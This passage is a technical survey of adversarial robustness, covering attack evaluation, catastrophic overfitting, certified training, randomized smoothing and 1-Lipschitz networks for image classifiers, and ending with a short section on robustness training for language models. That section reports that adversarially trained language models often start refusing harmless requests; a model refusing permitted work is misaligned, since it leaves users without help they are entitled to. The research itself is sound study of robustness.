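PGD can fail to fool a network for reasons unrelated to robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two: a fixed step size may not suit the network, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, can become flat when the network is very confident. For example, multiplying all of a network's class scores by 100 changes no prediction, but it can push the probability of the chosen class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, and the network looks robust. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero at almost every pixel. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

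Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve them when progress slows. One of these keeps the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a variant of

$$-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 altered versions of the image.

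Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. AutoAttack's figures are still upper estimates, but they can be compared across models because the attack needs no tuning for each one.

### Cost at different radii

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, trained a separate WideResNet-28-10, a widely used network, on CIFAR-10 for each radius. They compared training methods that take only one attack step. By Bartoldson and colleagues' count, a training step with these methods takes less than twice the compute of an ordinary one. RS-FGSM takes one full-sized step from a random starting point. Their own method, lᵖ-FGSM, starts from the unmodified image and changes pixels with weak gradients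 less than other pixels. The table gives accuracy in percent. Robust accuracy is measured against a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

| Radius | Clean, RS-FGSM | Robust, RS-FGSM | Clean, lᵖ-FGSM | Robust, lᵖ-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.9 | 80.9 | 91.1 | 80.8 |
| 4/255 | 90.7 | 68.2 | 88.1 | 69.6 |
| 6/255 | 88.3 | 57.2 | 83.2 | 59.2 |
| 8/255 | 83.6 | 0.0 | 81.7 | 51.3 |
| 10/255 | 82.2 | 0.0 | 76.6 | 45.9 |

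Bunzel reports 96.0% clean accuracy for the same network after ordinary training. With lᵖ-FGSM, clean accuracy is 4.9 points lower at a radius of 2/255 and 19.4 points lower at 10/255. Part of the loss may come from the short training schedule of 30 passes through the data, so the change from row to row is more informative. Doubling the radius from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 6.4 points.

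The zeros in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting, in which the network becomes robust to the one-step attack it trains on but loses all resistance to multi-step attacks. One step finds a damaging image only if the loss rises roughly linearly across the uncertainty set, and training can produce a network whose loss does not. Mehouachi and Jabari link the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. A step that moves every pixel equally differs most in direction from gradients of this kind.

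Clean accuracy does not show whether robust accuracy has collapsed. At 8/255, training with the plain one-step attack gave 84.9% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy against AutoAttack, while lᵖ-FGSM gave 79.8% and 42.4%. Someone comparing only clean accuracy would choose the network with no protection. The collapse can also vary between runs. In the experiments tested with AutoAttack, RS-FGSM kept 35.8% robust accuracy at 8/255 and collapsed only at 12/255. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the plain one-step method's robust accuracy fell to 0.08% at 6/255.

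Newer one-step methods avoid the collapse and recover most of the benefit of longer attacks. Mehouachi and Jabari reproduce results from a benchmark that trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with many methods under the same conditions. Training against a multi-step attack took 3.52 times as long as the plain one-step method and reached 82.4% clean accuracy and 50.5% robust accuracy against AutoAttack. LIET, a newer one-step method, took 1.31 times as long as the plain one and reached 80.7% clean and 50.0% robust accuracy.

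### Larger networks and more data

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much of the problem could be solved by scale. They trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on synthetic CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 8/255. Seven versions of image generators supplied the data. They ranged from poor imitations of the real photographs to very close ones, and the training sets contained between 5 million and 100 million images. From these runs they fitted formulas for the loss on attacked test images, the main one being

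$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term falls as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and dataset. B and E also depend on the quality of the images, so poor data limits what scale can achieve. The fitted formula predicted the loss well on datasets left out of the fit.

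The formula implies that, with good data, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. Earlier work had used networks that were too large for the compute used to train them. A network with 79 million parameters raised robust accuracy by about one point, to 71.6%, with the same training compute as the previous best network, which had 267 million. Some of the compute used in earlier papers was therefore unnecessary.

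Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, trained on 500 million images, reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy against AutoAttack. It therefore got 6.3% of test images wrong without any attack, and the attack fooled it on another 20.0%. Bartoldson and colleagues contrast such robust accuracy figures with the nearly 100% clean accuracy of the best ordinary classifiers. That gap of about 26 points does not measure the accuracy lost to robust training, because 20 of the points are vulnerability that the training failed to remove, and an ordinary network would do far worse under the same attack.

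The robust network scores 5.8 points lower on clean accuracy than the best ordinary model in Bunzel's survey, which reaches 99.5%. It scores only about two points lower than the survey's ordinary wide residual networks, which reach between 95.3% and 96.0%. The second comparison understates the loss, because the robust network learned from hundreds of millions of additional images, and extra images help ordinary networks too, as Raghunathan and colleagues found with unlabelled photographs.

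Training the best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance on attacked images would take about 10³⁰, even with unlimited high-quality data. 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 would need about 3,000 years to do that many. The estimate extends a fitted curve nearly nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run and assumes that methods don't improve, so it is more useful as evidence against relying on scale alone than as a forecast.

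### Attacked images that no longer match their labels

The fitted curve also levels off at about 90% robust accuracy, so no amount of compute or data would take these methods to 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues examined whether this limit came from a flaw in their formula or in the test. Three of them, along with GPT-4, labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had got wrong.

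The people labelled about 64% of these images correctly on average. Assuming they would also have been right on the 7,371 images the network classified correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, which is close to the network's predicted limit.

Images that have lost their meaning account for only part of the roughly 10% human error. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if two of the four labellers, or one with high confidence, gave it the original label. By that rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. The attack had changed 39% of these so that most of the labellers and the network chose the same wrong class. The rest showed no clear object. People also mislabelled some images that others recognised, and some that nobody had attacked.

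When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images from the test, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimated human score rose to 96.5%. These figures rest on three people who all worked on the project. The attack also targeted the network, so their scores do not measure how people would do against an attack designed to fool people. Still, the agreement between the curve and the human scores suggests that part of the remaining error comes from a fault in the test.

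An uncertainty set can therefore be too large to be a fair requirement. Researchers use a limit on pixel changes as a stand-in for changes that preserve an image's content, but a large enough limit also allows changes that alter the content. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half the brightness scale can turn every image the same grey. The labelling study suggests that a limit of 8/255, about one-sixteenth of that size, already allows content to change in some CIFAR-10 images.

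If an attack changes an image so much that most people would call its original label wrong, a classifier must still give that label to meet the guarantee. Any clean accuracy lost for that purpose is a clear case of conservatism. This loss may occur in practice, because Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training also produce such invalid images. A network trained to label a picture resembling a dog as "cat" learns something false about real dogs.

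A smaller radius would exclude some invalid images but also many changes that people barely notice. Excluding only the changes that alter what an image shows would be better, but no simple formula describes them. The limit on each pixel remains popular partly because an attack can enforce it with one line of arithmetic.

### The best results so far

RobustBench is a public ranking of robust classifiers by accuracy against AutoAttack. Bunzel's July 2026 survey lists the leading model for each test, and the table compares each of these models with the best ordinary model for the same dataset. Figures are percentages, except in the last column, where they are percentage points.

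| Dataset and radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model | Difference in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.60 | 75.28 | 99.50 | 5.90 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 96.08 | 20.95 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 91.00 | 12.20 |

All three leaders use MeanSparse, a technique that modifies a robust network after training. They date from 2024, and the ranking has no newer entries. The leading models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) are similar to these. The best of the paper's four ImageNet classifiers, a Swin-L network with 197 million parameters, had 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images. The smallest, a ResNet-101 with 45 million parameters, had 71.0% clean and 42.2% robust accuracy.

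The differences in the table partly reflect better architectures. When Bunzel compared robust models only with ordinary models of exactly the same architecture, clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The 14.0-point average for CIFAR-100 is more reliable than the 17.5-point average that includes approximate matches, because the approximate match for the leading CIFAR-100 model is listed with 95.34% accuracy. Bunzel gives the same figure for that ordinary network on CIFAR-10, which is a much easier task.

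Published models with higher robust accuracy tend to have higher clean accuracy too. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at a radius of 8/255 average 93.7% on clean images, while all 98 models at that radius average 87.5%. Within a single method, raising β or the radius still lowers clean accuracy, but the leading models also use larger networks, more data and better training, which improve both measures. Since 2017, developers have thus made up for part of the lost accuracy by using more compute and data.

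Developers with smaller budgets still lose much more accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026), which proposes a way to improve both clean and robust accuracy, compares methods on a small network, PreActResNet-18. An established method, AWP, reached 81.1% clean and 50.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training of the closely related ResNet-18 gives 93.0% clean accuracy in Bunzel's survey, about 12 points more.

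Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one can recover clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, one such hybrid, has a clean accuracy of 95.2%, the highest among the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel's survey covers at a radius of 8/255.

### Similarity to human vision

Adversarial training may also make a network's vision more like a person's. Reznik and colleagues cite several experiments in which images designed to produce a particular response in a robust network had related effects on people's judgments or on activity in monkeys' visual cortex. In another experiment, researchers created images that an ordinary and a robust network classified differently, and people's classifications tended to match the robust network's.

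Their own experiment shows that the similarity between robust classifiers and people is limited. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched people's choices on about half of the pictures made with it, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85% to 87% of the time. The four classifiers had to average 50%, because each choice matched exactly one of the two that disagreed, but their similar scores show that none was consistently closer to people than the others.

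In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues chose the pictures to be difficult for robust networks, so the difference would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

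## What a proof costs: certified training and randomized smoothing

The classifiers at the top of RobustBench have withstood attacks, but nobody has proved how they behave across the whole uncertainty set. A developer who wants a proof can train a network so that a verifier can bound its outputs, take a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of each input, or build the network from parts that cannot amplify a change. These approaches differ in what they prove, how much accuracy they lose, and how much computing time they need.

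### Interval bounds, layer by layer

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, is the cheapest way to bound a network's outputs, and most certified training methods use it. It replaces each pixel with an interval that runs from ε below the pixel's value to ε above it, then works out the intervals that each layer produces in turn. If the intervals entering a layer have centres μ and half-widths r, a layer with weights W and constants b gives

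$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For the linear classifier with weights (2, −1), the input (1, 0.5) and ε = 0.2, the new centre is 1.5 and the new half-width is 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6. The interval runs from 0.9 to 2.1, and its lower end is exactly the worst-case margin in the earlier example.

After each such layer, most networks apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. IBP applies it to both ends of the interval, so an interval from −1 to 2 becomes 0 to 2. After the last layer, the verifier subtracts the highest possible score of each wrong class from the lowest possible score of the correct class. If every difference is positive, no change within the radius can alter the prediction. IBP training calculates the ordinary loss from these pessimistic differences.

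The bounds are exact for one linear layer but become loose in deeper networks, because IBP does not track how neurons depend on one another. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons both compute ReLU(x), and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true output is always 0, but IBP gives the interval [−1, 1] because its bounds allow one neuron to be 0 while the other is 1.

The error can grow exponentially with depth. For example, a layer might turn two numbers into their sum and difference, each divided by √2. Applying this layer twice returns the original numbers, but IBP multiplies the interval's half-width by √2 each time. After six such layers, the interval is eight times too wide.

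Training on these bounds favours networks whose calculations don't depend on cancellation, which restricts what they can learn. It also switches neurons off, since a neuron that always outputs zero has an interval of zero width. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, a network trained purely on IBP bounds for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had 56.0% certified accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 67.5%, 21 points lower than after adversarial training.

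### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

A method called CROWN gives tighter bounds by bounding each neuron with straight lines that depend on the input, so that terms can still cancel. For the two identical neurons above, it gives x − x = 0, which is correct. Yet researchers have often found that training with tighter bounds produces worse networks than training with looser ones.

Melis and colleagues cite an explanation by Nikola Jovanović and co-authors, who argue that tighter bounds make the training loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. CROWN's lower line for a ReLU illustrates the problem. If the neuron's input interval extends further above zero than below it, the line has a slope of 1. Otherwise it is flat at zero. When the interval runs from −1 to 1, a tiny change in the weights can switch the line from one to the other, and the lower bound at an input of −1 then jumps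 from −1 to 0. The ends of an IBP interval change continuously with the weights, so gradient descent can follow them.

The disadvantage of tighter bounds depends on the radius and tuning. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN for the final output. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 2.7 points lower than IBP's at 8/255 but 1.1 points higher at 2/255. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned both methods much more thoroughly at 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 76.3% clean and 60.9% certified accuracy, compared with 69.2% and 56.0% for an IBP network. At 8/255, the best settings gave the CROWN part of the loss almost no weight by the end of training.

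### Mixing attack and proof losses

Newer methods reduce the accuracy lost to loose bounds by training partly on attacks. SABR first runs projected gradient descent to find a damaging image. It then draws a small box around that image, inside the full uncertainty set, and applies IBP only to that box. If the box is a tenth as wide as the full set, much less error accumulates as IBP carries it through the network.

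MTL-IBP keeps the full box but averages two losses:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

MTL-IBP is adversarial training at α = 0 and pure IBP training at α = 1. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues obtained 78.8% clean and 64.4% certified accuracy with MTL-IBP, which is 11 points more clean accuracy and 8 points more certified accuracy than with pure IBP.

Neither loss is an upper bound on the true worst case. SABR leaves out most of the uncertainty set, and MTL-IBP averages an underestimate with an overestimate. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove that the network is robust, and the guarantee has to come from a verifier that checks the trained network. The strongest verifiers use branch and bound. They pick a neuron whose input might be positive or negative, treat the two cases separately, and compute tighter bounds for each. They repeat this until they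 have proved every case, found a harmful input, or run out of time.

AD-CERT, the method that Melis and colleagues introduced in 2026, changes the attack part of the loss. An adversarially trained teacher network classifies the unmodified image, and the student network learns to give the same probabilities on the attacked image:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,D\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x),\,p_{\text{student}}(x+\delta)\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

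D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in TRADES. The teacher's probabilities give the student a finite target. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling however high the correct class's score rises. If the teacher gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 10%, the student's best score for "cat" is only log 8, or about 2.1, above its score for "dog". Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother. They also found that a student taught by an ordinary network had slightly lower certified accuracy at 8/255 than one taught by a robust network (35.4% against 35.8%).

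### Separating the cost of robustness from the cost of proof

AD-CERT's teacher and student use the same seven-layer design as an ordinarily trained network whose clean accuracy Mao and colleagues report, so the total loss of clean accuracy can be measured in two parts. The drop from the ordinary network to the teacher is the loss from making the network robust, and the further drop from the teacher to the student is the loss from making that robustness provable. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Accuracies are percentages, and losses are percentage points.

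| Dataset and radius | Ordinary | Teacher | Student | Student, certified | Lost to robustness | Lost to provability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 88.67 | 79.21 | 65.08 | 2.60 | 9.46 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 73.55 | 53.69 | 35.84 | 17.72 | 19.86 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.78 | 40.06 | 28.19 | 1.18 | 6.72 |

At the small radii, provability accounts for about four fifths of the loss. At 8/255 the split depends on the teacher, and it is nearly even with the one in the table. Melis and colleagues tried four teachers, with clean accuracies from 73.55% to 78.95%. The most accurate was also slightly more robust to AutoAttack than the teacher in the table, and its student had 53.49% clean accuracy. With that teacher, robustness accounts for 12.3 points of the loss and provability for 25.5. The total loss is close to 38 points with every teacher, so the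 larger share for provability is probably the fairer estimate.

Robust accuracy falls much less than clean accuracy. At 8/255, the teacher in the table classified 42.0% of test images correctly under AutoAttack and the student 36.7%, a difference of 5.3 points. The other 14.6 points of lost clean accuracy come from a drop in the share of images that the network classifies correctly but an attack can make it misclassify. A user under constant attack loses little by choosing the student, but most users mainly have ordinary inputs, and the student classifies only about half of those correctly.

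The larger loss at 8/255 matches the settings that Melis and colleagues chose. They gave the IBP term of the training objective a weight of 0.5 at 8/255, compared with 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.005 on TinyImageNet. Wider input intervals produce looser bounds, so training must constrain the network more to keep them usable.

Certified training can reduce clean accuracy only slightly on an easy task such as recognizing handwritten digits. At a radius of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the AD-CERT student had 99.25% clean and 98.53% certified accuracy, against 99.50% clean accuracy for ordinary training. The loss is larger on harder photographs, even at a tiny radius. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports results for a related method, CC-Dist, on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. At a radius of 1/255, the teacher had 40.3%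 clean accuracy and the student 28.2%. CC-Dist certified only 14.1% of the test images, averaged over repeated runs.

CC-Dist trains its student to match the activations in the teacher's last hidden layer, while AD-CERT trains its student to match the teacher's final probabilities. In De Palma's experiments on TinyImageNet, CC-Dist reached 43.8% clean accuracy, 3.7 points more than AD-CERT, with almost the same certified accuracy. The loss of clean accuracy from provability in the table is therefore partly specific to AD-CERT.

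### How much of the cost is poor tuning

Kaulen and colleagues drew their trade-off curves using an automatic search with 300 training runs for each method and radius. They judged candidates with verifiers that need little compute and ran the compute-intensive one only on the best candidates. The table compares CIFAR-10 results at radius 8/255 from Mao and colleagues' earlier benchmark with one point from each of the new curves.

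| Method | Clean, Mao and colleagues | Certified, Mao and colleagues | Clean, Kaulen and colleagues | Certified, Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 48.51 | 35.28 | 52.59 | 35.09 |
| CROWN-IBP | 48.25 | 32.59 | 52.47 | 34.41 |
| SABR | 52.71 | 35.34 | 54.93 | 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 35.41 | 54.18 | 35.27 |

In the earlier results, MTL-IBP had almost six points more clean accuracy than plain IBP, but after tuning the difference is 1.6 points. All four methods contribute to the combined curve at this radius, so several years of new methods have brought little improvement there. Much of the improvement in IBP came from mixing in the ordinary loss early in training and gradually phasing it out, a step that later researchers had dropped as unnecessary.

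At smaller radii the newer methods have an advantage, and tuning improves them further. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a tuned SABR network had 82.0% clean and 64.1% certified accuracy. That cuts the gap to the adversarially trained teacher from 9.5 points to 6.7, though certified accuracy is one point lower than AD-CERT's. On TinyImageNet, tuned MTL-IBP had 39.8% clean and 30.7% certified accuracy. Its certified accuracy was 2.5 points higher than AD-CERT's, at about the same clean accuracy. Melis and colleagues did little tuning, so AD-CERT might improve by a similar amount with more.

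All these scores are somewhat too high, because researchers in this field usually choose their settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for comparability, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a validation set taken from the training images. Every curve was worse at 2/255, and nearly every one was worse at 8/255. The search also trains only one model per setting, which favours lucky runs. When they retrained the selected settings with three random seeds, some were no longer on the curve. They therefore disregard differences of less than half a point.

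Better tuning may not improve interval-based training much further. Mao and colleagues compared six certified training methods on handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3. All six failed to certify the same 452 of the 10,000 test images. If the methods failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be about zero. Some images therefore seem to be hard for every method of this kind.

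### The time needed for verification

Certified training takes little more compute than adversarial training. By Melis and colleagues' count, an IBP step takes twice as long as an ordinary training step. An MTL-IBP step with an eight-step attack takes ten times as long as an ordinary step, compared with nine times for adversarial training. The network then has to be verified one image at a time, which can take far longer than training. On part of an A100 chip, AD-CERT's CIFAR-10 network for 2/255 took about 7 hours to train and 73 hours to verify.

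Melis and colleagues already save computation by running AutoAttack first and discarding every image on which it fools the model. They then try IBP, move on to tighter bounds if it fails, and use branch and bound only for the images that remain. An image that takes longer than 1,000 seconds counts as uncertified, so certified accuracy partly reflects the time limit.

Shortening the verification time limit loses very little. Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 for CIFAR-10, and the trade-off curves stayed the same. At 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. For TinyImageNet, they needed a limit of 250 seconds. Verifiers apparently certify most images quickly if they can certify them at all.

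Networks with higher clean accuracy can also be harder to verify. AD-CERT's network for 8/255 took only 10 hours to verify, because heavier IBP training had made its bounds tighter. A developer can therefore recover some accuracy by training less on IBP bounds and spending more time on verification. This suits a laboratory that certifies a fixed test set, but is less practical for a deployed system that needs a certificate for every new image.

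### Deriving the randomized smoothing radius

Randomized smoothing classifies an input by a vote over copies with normally distributed noise added. The proof treats the base classifier, which labels the copies, as a black box. The method therefore doesn't need to bound the network, and it works with networks far too large for the verifiers above.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the largest radius that such a vote can guarantee. Suppose there are two classes, the noise added to each pixel value has standard deviation σ, and the base classifier assigns a share p of the noisy copies, more than half, to class A. The radius depends on how far an attacker can lower class A's share by adding a change δ to the image.

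The answer has to hold for every base classifier that gives class A to a share p of the copies. Cohen and colleagues show that the most vulnerable one divides the inputs with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and gives class A to everything on the near side. Only the noise along the direction of δ matters for this classifier, and that noise follows an ordinary bell curve. For a share p of the curve to lie on the near side, the boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The attack moves the centre of the noise towards the boundary, so class A's share becomes

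$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared components. Class A keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary, where exactly half of the noise falls on each side. The certified radius is therefore

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58. With p = 90%, the radius falls to 0.32. The same formula holds for more than two classes, since the other classes together have a share of at most 1 − p. No proof that uses only p can certify a larger radius, because the classifier with the flat boundary fails just beyond it.

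Random noise can support a proof in smoothing, although Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on it barely helped against attacks. Smoothing adds noise to the input for every prediction, and this noise is much larger than the attack. An ImageNet input at the usual resolution has 150,528 pixel values, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 97. An attack of length 0.5 barely shifts the noisy copies, and the vote depends only on those copies.

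### What smoothing costs

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of the input. They use a lower confidence limit that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. If 99,000 of the copies get the same label, the limit is about 98.9% and the radius in the example falls from 0.58 to 0.57.

Small samples severely limit the radius. If all 100 copies agree, the lower limit is only 93.3%, and the largest certifiable radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.38. With 100,000 copies, all agreeing, the largest radius is 0.95. A larger radius needs more noise, which hides more of the image, as Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results show.

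| Radius | Noise σ | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 37 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 19 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44 | 12 |

Certifying one ImageNet image with randomized smoothing took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds and accuracy was 65%, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote across copies was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker may be able to force many more abstentions by altering images so that the vote is nearly tied.

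The base classifier must classify very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues instead passed each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, and gave the result to an ordinary classifier, without retraining either model. A single denoising step worked better than the usual gradual process, probably because each extra step adds new noise and loses information.

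On ImageNet, this method certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, with 82.8% clean accuracy. The classifier alone has 88.6%, so the certificate reduced clean accuracy by 5.8 points. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 97.9% to 88.1%, or to 91.2% after fine-tuning. The method loses its advantage over specially trained models at large radii. At a radius of 3.0 on ImageNet, it certified 13.1% of images, while the best specially trained models certified more than 20%.

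Reducing the loss of accuracy this way takes much more computation and data. The two ImageNet models have 857 million parameters in total and, according to Carlini and colleagues, take 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 chip. At that rate, processing the 10,000 copies used for each certificate would take about four hours. The CIFAR-10 models process 825 images a second, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes.

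More recent work has not clearly improved on these figures. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, combined smoothing with layers of limited sensitivity and added noise inside the network. At a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, their method certified 55.6% of images with 72.3% clean accuracy, well below the 2022 results with pretrained models. Their comparison with older methods needs caution because it lists standard smoothing at 0% for this radius and σ = 0.25, where Cohen and colleagues certified 49%.

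Denoised smoothing is also used against other threats. In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) use it in certificates for classifiers that learn from a few examples, some of which an attacker may have altered.

### Comparing guarantees across distance measures

Guarantees from smoothing with normal noise cover changes up to a given total length, while the radii for certified training limit the change to each pixel value separately. Cohen and colleagues note that a change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. A limit of 8/255 on each pixel value rules out the first two but allows every pixel to change at once.

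A guarantee for one measure implies a weaker guarantee for the other. If each of d pixel values changes by at most ε, the total length of the change is at most ε√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a change of 2/255 in each has a length of 0.43. The fine-tuned model from Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of CIFAR-10 images at a length of 0.5, so those certificates also cover every attack at 2/255. AD-CERT certified 65.1% at 2/255, but its clean accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 91.2% for the fine-tuned model.

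This comparison favours smoothing. The smoothed classifier has 87 million parameters and was trained on millions of additional photographs, whereas AD-CERT used a small network and CIFAR-10 alone. Smoothing's certificates can also be false, though rarely. Even so, the 12-point difference suggests that much of the clean accuracy lost in certified training comes from requiring a deterministic proof that a verifier can complete, and from the small networks that result from this requirement.

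The advantage does not extend to larger radii or larger images. On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 in every pixel value has a length of 1.74, and the smoothed model's certified accuracy has already fallen to 35.5% at a radius of 1.0. On ImageNet, a certified radius of 0.5 covers a change of only a third of a brightness step in every pixel value. The usual ImageNet radius of 4/255 corresponds to a length of 6.1, twice the largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' table.

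### Networks with bounded sensitivity

A 1-Lipschitz network is built so that its outputs cannot change by more than its input does. If no pixel changes by more than ε, no class score changes by more than ε. An attack can then lower the correct class's score by at most ε and raise another's by at most ε, so the prediction is safe if the correct class leads by more than 2ε. Checking this takes one ordinary run of the network, with no verifier or noisy copies of the input.

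Building a useful network under this restriction is difficult. An ordinary neuron sums weighted inputs, so small changes to many inputs add up. SortNet, the best-performing design for pixel limits, builds on neurons that measure a distance instead. The simplest such neuron outputs the largest difference between any input and its weight. If each input moves by at most ε, the output also moves by at most ε, however many inputs there are. But the output then depends on only one input, so most gradients are zero and training is harder.

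Melis and colleagues compare SortNet's published results with AD-CERT's.

| Dataset and radius | SortNet, clean | SortNet, certified | AD-CERT, clean | AD-CERT, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72 | 56.94 | 79.21 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84 | 40.39 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69 | 18.18 | 40.06 | 28.19 |

SortNet does worse than ReLU networks at the small radii, where ReLU networks can keep most of their flexibility and the verifier can handle the hard cases. At 8/255, SortNet has the highest certified accuracy by more than four points and slightly better clean accuracy. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius, which would fit Kaulen and colleagues' finding that better tuning hardly raises these networks' certified accuracy there.

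SortNet's 40.4% certified accuracy is also close to the 42% robust accuracy of AD-CERT's adversarially trained teachers. At 8/255, then, a network can be certified without being much less robust than a small adversarially trained one. Its clean accuracy is still much lower, about 55% compared with as much as 79% for the teachers. The leading adversarially trained model on RobustBench is far ahead of both, but it is much larger and was trained on far more data. De Palma notes that generated images also improve 1-Lipschitz networks, so scale, rather than the need for a proof, may explain part of that difference.

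## What robustness training costs language models

The robust image classifiers measured so far only had to give an image the same label after an adversary made small changes to its pixels. Developers of language models usually want a guarantee that the model won't help with certain harmful requests, however someone phrases them. When researchers adapted adversarial training to this aim, the models usually kept most of their knowledge, but many started refusing harmless requests.

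### Why the image method does not carry over directly

Limiting pixel changes roughly preserves an image's content, but no equally good limit exists for text. Two versions of the same request may have no words in common, while one added word can make a harmful request harmless. An uncertainty set that is small by any simple measure of distance therefore leaves out most versions of a harmful request, and a large one includes requests that the model should answer. Text also comes in whole words, so a search for damaging inputs can't follow the gradient in small steps as it does with pixels. It has to try many candidates, so each training step takes a lot of compute.

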